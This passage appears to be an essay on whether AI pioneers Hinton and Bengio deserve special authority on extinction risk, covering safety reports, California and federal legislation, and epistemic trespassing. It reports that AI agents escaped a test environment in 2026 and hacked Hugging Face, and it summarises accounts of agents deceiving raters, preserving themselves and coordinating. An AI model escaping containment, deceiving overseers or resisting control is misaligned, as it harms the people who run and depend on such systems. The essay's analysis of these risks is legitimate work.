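The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. In its announcement, Britain introduced him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the United Nations' scientific advisory board. His prestige visibly helped him get this official position, though he had also spent that year writing about the dangers of AI in detail, which most Turing laureates had not.

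The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques might reduce those risks. It does not recommend policies. An interim version came out in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, with about 75 contributing experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025 with 96, and the second in February 2026 with more than 100. Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, because a yearly report was going out of date too quickly.

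Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members to an advisory panel for the first full edition. Panel members comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. Bengio and his writers have more freedom than those climate scientists, but governments can more easily disown the resulting report.

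On the most contested subject, loss of control, the 2025 edition reports a range of opinion instead of presenting the chair's strong views as a consensus. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. The senior advisers included both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about extinction. The interim version printed an objection from Ireland's member of the panel, who thought its language might give readers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anybody did.

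Reporting disagreement in this way protects the report against the charge that it is one man's opinion. It also means that officials can't learn from the report whether Bengio or LeCun is right about extinction. The report endorses the subject to governments as one that deserves study.

The report has not kept safety at the top of the agenda. Bengio's team released the 2025 edition for a summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Time magazine, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after backing the previous one. The American government had changed in the meantime, though the science had not become more reassuring.

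In Brussels, Bengio has come closer to writing binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause very large-scale harm, and a code of practice spells out how to meet those duties. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against such harm, one of four groups that drafted the code. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. Legislators had already settled the duties when Bengio became chair, so his influence was limited to how companies would meet them, and he shared it with the other chairs and with hundreds of participants who sent in comments.

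### Rival endorsers in California

The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best-documented case of famous scientists trying to get a law passed or stopped. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

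Wiener's press releases quoted Hinton calling the bill's approach "very sensible". In August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed a letter that called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

Eminent scientists also opposed the bill. LeCun and Ng both campaigned against it, arguing mainly that it would punish the makers of a general technology for what other people did with it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection used in the competition that Hinton's team won in 2012, wrote that the bill would harm academic research and small companies. When Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, announced her opposition to the bill, she cited Li and called her California's top AI academic. Politicians on either side could therefore quote a celebrated scientist, so these quotations gave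 voters very little evidence about which side was right.

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by large majorities at the end of August. Endorsements from Hinton and Bengio may have helped, but Wiener had also accepted amendments that weakened the bill, and Democrats, who control the legislature, generally favoured regulating technology companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote that, after the amendments, the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

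Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it did not distinguish between critical and trivial uses of a model. He did not name any of the scientists. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry.

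The size of the industry and its lobbying are a more likely explanation for the veto than LeCun's or Ng's reputation. The most decorated scientists disagreed about the bill, and more Turing Award winners supported it than opposed it. But scientists' reputations did matter to how Newsom presented the decision. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, whom his office introduced as the "godmother of AI", would help the state develop better safeguards, together with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court.

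Their group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 53 with the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (enacted, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
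| Safety plan | Developer must write one and follow it | Large developer must publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Up to $1 million for each violation of the duties to disclose, report and comply |

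SB 53 is the main law enacted in this episode, and it is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill that Hinton and Bengio had called the minimum. Newsom and Wiener both credited the group's report when they explained SB 53, so the most influential authority in public was a panel that Newsom had picked himself and whose most famous member had opposed SB 1047. The pioneers may still deserve some indirect credit, since there would probably have been no panel without the fight over that bill.

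Hinton and Bengio also supported New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. Famous supporters seem to have helped more in getting a strong bill through a legislature than in persuading a governor with an industry to protect.

### The alarm of September 2026

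In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped the company's secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. Reports of other escapes followed. On 4 September, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Congress was doing almost nothing in response. Twenty representatives had asked for open hearings, and a staff member told her that such requests had vanished "into the August recess void".

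Within days, workers at the AI companies made the matter much harder to ignore. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither the company nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, took the dangers seriously. Other current and former employees also spoke out. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him.

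Bengio joined in, warning in AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that humanity was losing control. He cited the companies' alarm to support his own, saying there is "a reason that companies are saying this is going too fast", whereas in 2023 the companies' leaders had gained credibility from signing a statement alongside him.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who wants a pause in AI development, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September by Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters as he left that there was perhaps a year to set limits (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*).

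Sanders called the briefing in response to a recent AI hack and Coxon's post about resigning, according to his letter, which Curi (2026) obtained for *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. He promised his colleagues "some of the leading experts in the world", and having Hinton, a Nobel laureate, there surely made the invitation more attractive and gave the meeting more authority.

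The same goes for the bill that Sanders presented a week later with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) dates the launch to 23 September. Hinton can't have talked Sanders into the ban at the briefing, since Irwin was already reporting the proposal on 4 September. She connects Sanders's demand for a ban to posts by Cotra and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the Hugging Face attack.

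In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, and Hinton appeared with Sanders at Georgetown University the following month. Sanders could have taken the idea from them then and waited for an occasion to use it. If so, they influenced the agenda slowly, in a way that would not show up in letters and press releases from a single month.

Most of Congress was not ready for anything so drastic. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several milder bills, none with enough support to pass:

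- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown.
- John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that they had not yet released.

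Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a Senate bill within days. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups suspected that the result would let the industry police itself. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the industry should police itself. He called the fears of extinction overstated and warned that a moratorium would give China the lead. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the window for passing anything before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut".

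In six posts on 14 September, President Trump rejected the warnings, calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and comparing it to what he calls the global warming scam. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and clever president, and that the country had one, a claim also reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He singled out Amodei, accusing him of posing as a "perfect little angel", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026). He asked why the heads of an industry would want regulation that could bankrupt them, which is a fair question about chief executives but does not apply to a retired professor. Scientific prestige is unlikely to have much influence on a president who has dismissed climate science on the same grounds.

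Yet on 29 September, two weeks after these posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

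It is not clear why the president went from calling the danger a hoax to signing an accord about it. Falling share prices, voters' anger about data centres and the companies' own wishes are all plausible reasons. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to the White House, so the companies were involved in the talks from the start. There is no public evidence that Hinton or Bengio played a role in them. In Europe, too, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, responded to the alarm by inviting the largest AI laboratories to talks. She wanted to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", which again credits the companies.

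The day after Trump signed the accord, a Senate subcommittee under Hawley heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, who has no famous result in machine learning. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) puts the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and quotes a researcher still at OpenAI to support his warning. In 2023 a similar panel had called a Turing laureate. By the autumn of 2026, experience inside a leading company was also enough to qualify a witness, and was perhaps more useful, since senators wanted to know what was happening inside these companies.

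### Public money for LawZero

On the day of Hinton's briefing, Canada and Germany announced that they would fund Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, with up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), or about US$216 million. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that could monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm.

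The governments had been preparing this since the winter, although the timing suggests a response to the September alarm. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), a press release of 14 February, lists LawZero as a possible area for cooperation. On 19 February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, disclosed that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026).

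Solomon has given two reasons. In February he argued that safety research "must evolve alongside capability", which is close to Bengio's view. In September he spoke mainly of "strengthening Canada’s sovereign AI capacity", quoted in Riehl (2026), *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies, is also the main theme of the February press release. Both governments wanted to spend money on AI at home, and a Canadian laboratory with a world-famous founder, a Canadian data centre and an office in Berlin suited them, so they might have funded it even if they had thought extinction far-fetched.

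Bengio's name nevertheless seems to have mattered more here than in any of the legislative fights. The February release describes LawZero as the work of a "Turing Prize winner". He also had long-standing connections in Ottawa. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told a parliamentary committee that Bengio sat on a group advising the government on safe AI and that the department had a good relationship with LawZero, according to openparliament.ca. LawZero was 15 months old in September 2026 and had started with a reported US$30 million from private donors. Two governments would probably not have promised such a young organisation several times that amount if its founder had been unknown.

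However, paying Bengio to build AI is different from believing him about its dangers. He won his prizes for designing learning systems, and Canada and Germany have hired him to design another one, so they are relying on his prestige for work close to the work that earned it.

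## The case for giving the pioneers' warnings extra weight

A voter who fears extinction because Bengio does is relying on his prestige, which is less closely connected with extinction risk than with the research that Canada and Germany are funding. Most arguments for this kind of reliance appeal to what the scientists know, what they once got right, and why they changed their minds. The philosopher Huw Price argues from the size of the possible disaster, and his argument depends much less on the scientists.

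### Knowledge of how AI systems learn

When Hinton left Google, the newsletter of Ng's own company, DeepLearning.AI, called his thoughts on AI risks "exceptionally well informed" in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. The reasoning behind such remarks is that how dangerous AI is depends partly on what AI systems can become, and that people who understand how the systems learn can judge that better than people who don't.

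Hinton's reasons for alarm show what a pioneer's understanding of the technology can contribute. According to MIT Sloan, he long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but gave up that view after comparing how brains and digital computers share what they learn.

Digital computers can run exactly the same network on many machines. Suppose that n copies of a network start with the same weights, w, and each processes different data. Copy number i computes a list of numbers, gᵢ, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase its errors fastest. The copies average their lists, and all of them move their weights a small step, η, in the opposite direction:

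new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Every copy has now learned a little from data that only one of them processed. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat this any number of times.

Brains can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains are wired the same way. The same is true of low-power analog computers that exploit the quirks of a particular piece of hardware, for which Hinton had been trying to find a learning algorithm. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls such computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine can acquire the knowledge only slowly, by learning to mimic the older one's outputs as a pupil learns from a teacher.

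Copies of a neural network can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. At that rate, reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, since a good teacher's sentence is worth more than the same number of bits from a network, but even a large correction would leave a wide gap. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, speaking to the BBC, likened this sharing to 10,000 people all knowing whatever any one of them had learned.

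He also came to think that digital networks have the better learning algorithm. In 2022 he proposed an alternative to backpropagation that was closer to what a brain might do. According to a comment under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 online essay, he realised while working on the alternative that backpropagation was going to be better. The abstract of *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge in May 2023, ends with his belief that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

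Hinton began to expect superhuman AI sooner when he came to think that digital networks might learn better than the brain. If the brain learns better, engineers must find out why before machines can overtake people, and nobody knows how long that will take. If digital networks already learn better, bigger networks and more data might be enough. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views and that the machines were now "very close" to human intelligence.

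All of this concerns how capable AI will be. To conclude that it could cause a catastrophe, Hinton needs a further step, and he argues for it much as the philosophers who made the case before him did. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton argued in September 2026 that an AI will derive subgoals, such as staying in operation and taking control, from whatever goal people give it. He granted that a very smart AI, told to reduce carbon dioxide, would realise that nobody meant it to get rid of people, but he worried that current systems care about achieving the goal and not about human well-being. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gives him some special authority on how soon superhuman AI might arrive, but much less on this further step.

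Bengio has done more to connect the danger with how networks learn. On 11 September 2026 he published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which offers hypotheses about why AI agents escaped and attacked other systems that summer. Developers first train a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so the model picks up patterns that reflect those goals. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that behaviour judged good becomes more likely. Some of this training rewards whatever human raters approve of, so it can reward the model for flattering or deceiving them.

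Like Hinton, Bengio expects systems to develop a subgoal of staying in operation, and he adds that agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate. Because larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, he expects such misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already traced the risk of losing control to current training methods.

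In 2023, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that training models to please human annotators might lead them to use deception to obtain rewards. He described part of the mechanism three years before the incident, which is harder than explaining it afterwards, and an expert on learning would be expected to notice it. This seems to be the best evidence that technical knowledge can help in judging danger as well as capability.

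The same FAQ also supplies a good objection. Bengio invites experts to estimate the probabilities of four statements, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
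- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

He then approximates the risk of catastrophe as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. Suppose that A, B and C each have a probability of 50%. If existing defences would work 90% of the time, the risk is just under 4%. If they would work half the time, it is almost 19%.

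D makes the answer five times larger. It is a question about police forces, hospitals, computer security and armies, and someone who designs learning algorithms has no special knowledge of these. B is mainly about human malice. The pioneers' expertise bears directly on A and on much of C, and Bengio says the poll needs "background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI". Critics who think he and Hinton go beyond their expertise accuse them of epistemic trespassing. The pioneers' knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason to trust them on some of the inputs than to adopt their view of the total.

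### Decades of backing an unpopular idea

Many younger researchers also know how neural networks learn. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* is about whether the three famous pioneers' warnings deserve more weight than the views of these colleagues. The essayist had a friend who was unconvinced by arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023, and wonders whether the friend was right to change his mind so much because of one expert.

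The essayist thinks the pioneers deserve as much credence as any other deep learning expert because they have worked in the field for 30 to 40 years. They know less about the details of current models than the people building them. By the essayist's count, the three had produced only one big paper in the previous five years. If their warnings deserve extra weight, the reason must be something other than their technical expertise.

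The case for giving the pioneers' warnings extra weight usually rests on their history. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, said on the radio that Hinton had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would work, and had "ultimately been proven right". When the pioneers began, the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The pioneers disagreed with most of their field about what learning machines could become, and the field later adopted their view. That dispute is close to part of today's question about AI risk, so the argument is that their judgement deserves some trust now.

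The essayist accepts a version of this argument and says that, by the same logic, people should give less weight to the views of AI researchers whose own approaches have achieved less than deep learning. The essayist's examples are Judea Pearl, who worries about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't and who argued against Bengio in the Munk debate.

But the pioneers may have been right about neural networks for the wrong reasons, in which case their success doesn't show much understanding of them. Hinton has said that he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist, and that symbolic reasoning was clearly not at the core of biological intelligence. In an interview reprinted by Technology Times, he said he had spent 50 years building computer models that learn a bit like the brain in order to understand the brain. The essayist argues that neural networks probably work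 because of their rich high-dimensional representations, which encode each thing as a long list of numbers, and that their resemblance to brains is mostly nominal. Backpropagation, for instance, is very unlike anything a brain seems to do.

A commenter replied that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because brains are so capable, and that its abilities may well depend on high-dimensional representations. The essayist answered that the pioneers still hadn't reasoned from first principles about how such networks would improve with more data and computing power. Both have a point. The pioneers were right that many simple connected units could learn what programmers had failed to write down as rules, and this was more than a lucky guess, but they were less right about why it would work.

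The objection is stronger against Hinton's warning. His early success came from his conviction that machines should be more like brains, but he became alarmed in 2023 after deciding that digital networks might be better because, unlike brains, they can share weights and use backpropagation. He had to give up, at least in part, the intuition that earned him his record before he became worried, so the record supports his newer judgement less than it might seem to.

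The pioneers' record is also subject to selection bias. At any time, many scientists are defending unpopular ideas, and most of those ideas fail without anyone outside the field hearing of them. The few scientists who turn out to be right become famous. Some were right through good judgement and some through luck, and we can't tell which from one success. LeCun also backed neural networks when they were unpopular, so having done so is no reason to believe Hinton over him.

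The essayist concludes that the pioneers deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight on this question than on most others. Almost nobody, including the pioneers, foresaw how fast AI would improve in the years before 2023, and the field has no experts comparable to the physicists who predicted the power of the atomic bomb. The friend was right to move towards Hinton's view but moved too far. This conclusion seems about right as far as the early bet goes, since the bet is one good result on a related question.

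### What changed their minds in 2023

The introduction to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* compares Bengio to the Manhattan Project physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb. People who make this comparison usually rely on an argument from conversion. Hinton and Bengio had a settled view that their work was good for the world, and giving it up was painful and went against some of their interests. People rarely do that without strong evidence or arguments, so Hinton and Bengio probably encountered some.

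Changing his mind about AI risk was painful for Bengio. He told TIME that it was like believing you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb. His August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers describes with unusual candour how his view changed.

For most of his career, Yoshua Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so limited that he found it hard to feel threatened. He read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. He was glad that some people studied safety, but he went on with his own work. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it performed. GPT-4 then reasoned clearly better, although its designers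 had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap in deliberate reasoning. He now thought human-level AI would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years. He gives this range 90% confidence in the August essay and 95% in the FAQ, so neither figure seems very precise. Hinton's argument about digital computers persuaded him that human-level systems would soon become superhuman. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

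How much Bengio's change of mind should persuade someone else depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that human-level AI is close, the ratio is well above one, because he knew so much about what the systems still lacked that his change of mind would be rather surprising if the claim were false. The ratio is much closer to one for the claim that AI will be catastrophic unless people take drastic measures. He changed his mind mostly because of how good ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, and they could have been just as good even if later systems turn out to be easy to control.

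The settled view that the pioneers gave up was largely about when AI would become dangerous. Bengio writes that he had been interested in the dangers for about a decade. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio how rogue AIs may arise* vaguely remembered asking him about them years before and getting a hedged answer that AI was still very far from such concerns. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, lists Hinton among the scientists who made the worry look respectable. Neither man seems to have had to abandon a refutation of the argument for danger, so their change of mind can't show that such a refutation fails.

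Feelings also contributed to Bengio's change of mind. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he already knew some of the safety arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. This doesn't make him wrong, and he may have been avoiding the arguments before. He warns in the August essay that researchers' need to see themselves as good can lead them to dismiss such thoughts. But his feelings for his family did not strengthen an argument he had read in 2019, and an outsider who infers new evidence from his new conviction will overestimate how much he had.

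A different objection is that the pioneers' reasons are now public. In its 2017 piece MIRI stated the principle that "argument screens off evidence from authority". Once you have assessed somebody's argument, it should matter little who they are. Anyone can use a chatbot and read Bengio's essays, and a reader who counts both the essays and Bengio's conversion as evidence is counting some of the same evidence twice.

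The principle holds fully only for readers who can assess the argument themselves, and most cannot. Bengio also did not put everything he knew into his essays. He based his guess that the gap in reasoning would soon close partly on his own unfinished research, and an expert's hunch about such work carries information that is hard to write down. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he similarly says that experts' intuitive estimates of the risk send "an important signal" because they draw on what experts have absorbed about the world.

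Anyone who treats scientists' changes of mind as evidence should also count the reassuring ones. In January 2026 Bengio said his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", according to Sharon Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* (2026). By September he was warning that humanity was losing control. The two statements are compatible, since someone can believe that a technical fix exists and have little hope that companies will use it. Still, few of those who cited his first change of mind as a reason to worry are likely to have cited the January one as reassurance.

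### Price's argument about the standard for dismissal

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) borrows from risk management the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such talk as fearmongering. Price is an emeritus professor of philosophy at Cambridge and a former academic director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped organise Hinton's Cambridge lecture.

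His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers first agreed with them, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about one in 100.

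Price argues that people who want to set aside the concern that AI might kill everyone need a much stronger case than those who raise it, because wrongly dismissing the danger is far worse than wrongly looking into it. This applies even to sceptics with real expertise in AI. Criminal courts similarly put most of the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so bad. Bengio takes the same position as Price in his 2024 essay, where he says that most arguments for not worrying fall far short of the evidence they would need.

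Price gives no formula, but ordinary expected-value reasoning supplies one. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that some precaution would remove, and c the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than c, or in other words if

p > c / (r × L)

When eight billion lives are at stake and the precaution is a research programme, even a very small probability of catastrophe can justify it. The argument therefore doesn't require the pioneers to be probably right. If a reader thinks there is only a one in ten chance that Hinton and Bengio are right about AI, and that the risk is 10% if they are, their warning alone adds one percentage point to the reader's estimate of the risk. Bengio told 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1% chance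 of something really bad is unacceptable to him.

An obvious objection is that this argument proves too much, since anyone could demand any precaution by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny, and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. Bengio replies to a similar charge by citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5%. Both replies depend on experts, because the low bar can exclude invented disasters only if somebody credible vouches for the real ones. Price admits that expertise was much clearer in the Challenger case, where the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted.

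This is a persuasive argument for investigating the risk, but it doesn't yield a probability. We have to supply p in the formula ourselves, and we can't infer from the size of L whether p is 1% or 50%. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That limit doesn't help us estimate the risk we face, and a rate per flight is awkward to apply to a technology that humanity will develop once.

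The argument also leaves the choice of policy open. A ban on superintelligence or a licensing system costs far more than a research programme, so c is larger, and r depends on whether companies and rival states would comply. Some remedies could also cause disasters. In his FAQ, Bengio considers the objection that fear of extinction might lead to authoritarian governments that watch everybody, and agrees that people must work hard to prevent this. Price's principle also implies a low bar for taking that danger seriously.

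Price stays within these limits, recommending only that people who work on the short-term and long-term risks of AI work together. Bengio goes further. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council on 23 September 2026 that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but that the severity of the risks was extraordinary. He asked for licensing, compulsory liability insurance and proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train. The severity of the risks justifies the Council's attention, but the case for compulsory insurance rests on claims about how companies respond to liability, and Bengio's Turing Award is not evidence for those claims.

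## The case that building AI confers no authority on its risks

If Bengio's Turing Award is no evidence about how companies respond to liability insurance, it may be no evidence about extinction either. Many critics of the 2023 warnings accept that Hinton and Bengio understand neural networks as well as anyone, but deny that this makes them experts on whether AI will kill everybody. Philosophers call the mistake of judging questions outside one's expertise epistemic trespassing, and have explained in some detail what is wrong with it.

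### What trespassers lack

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Linus Pauling as his main example. Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. The makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign and grew rich. Newspaper readers could easily have thought that vitamin C, being a chemical, was Pauling's subject.

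Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Prizes don't make someone an expert, and experts can be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. So someone who accuses Hinton of trespassing claims only that, if he is right about extinction, he is right partly by luck.

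Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs in a mass extinction, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all help answer. An expert in only one of these fields may lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. A palaeontologist, for instance, may not have seen the geologists' data, or may have the data but be unable to interpret them.

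In each case the palaeontologist has a reason to be less confident in her answer, even if nobody has found a mistake in it. A mechanic who has run one reliable test on an engine can ignore a second, because the first is enough. The palaeontologist can't reason this way once she knows that the question needs more than palaeontology.

Ballantyne objects to people giving confident answers to questions outside their field, not to their investigating those questions. He thinks trespassers should usually either learn the other field or give up their confidence. He does not say how far confidence should fall, so we can't use his account to decide whether someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% should move to 40% or to 5%.

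Trespassers might defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as most scientists would say of astrology, or that their own evidence settles the matter, which is unlikely while informed people are still arguing. Ballantyne expects the most popular defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. A machine learning scientist might argue, for example, that someone clever enough to work out how networks learn would also be good at predicting what governments will do.

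Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for over a century and found that it works best between very similar tasks. In one experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others when the experimenters changed its depth. But children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper in a school setting. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

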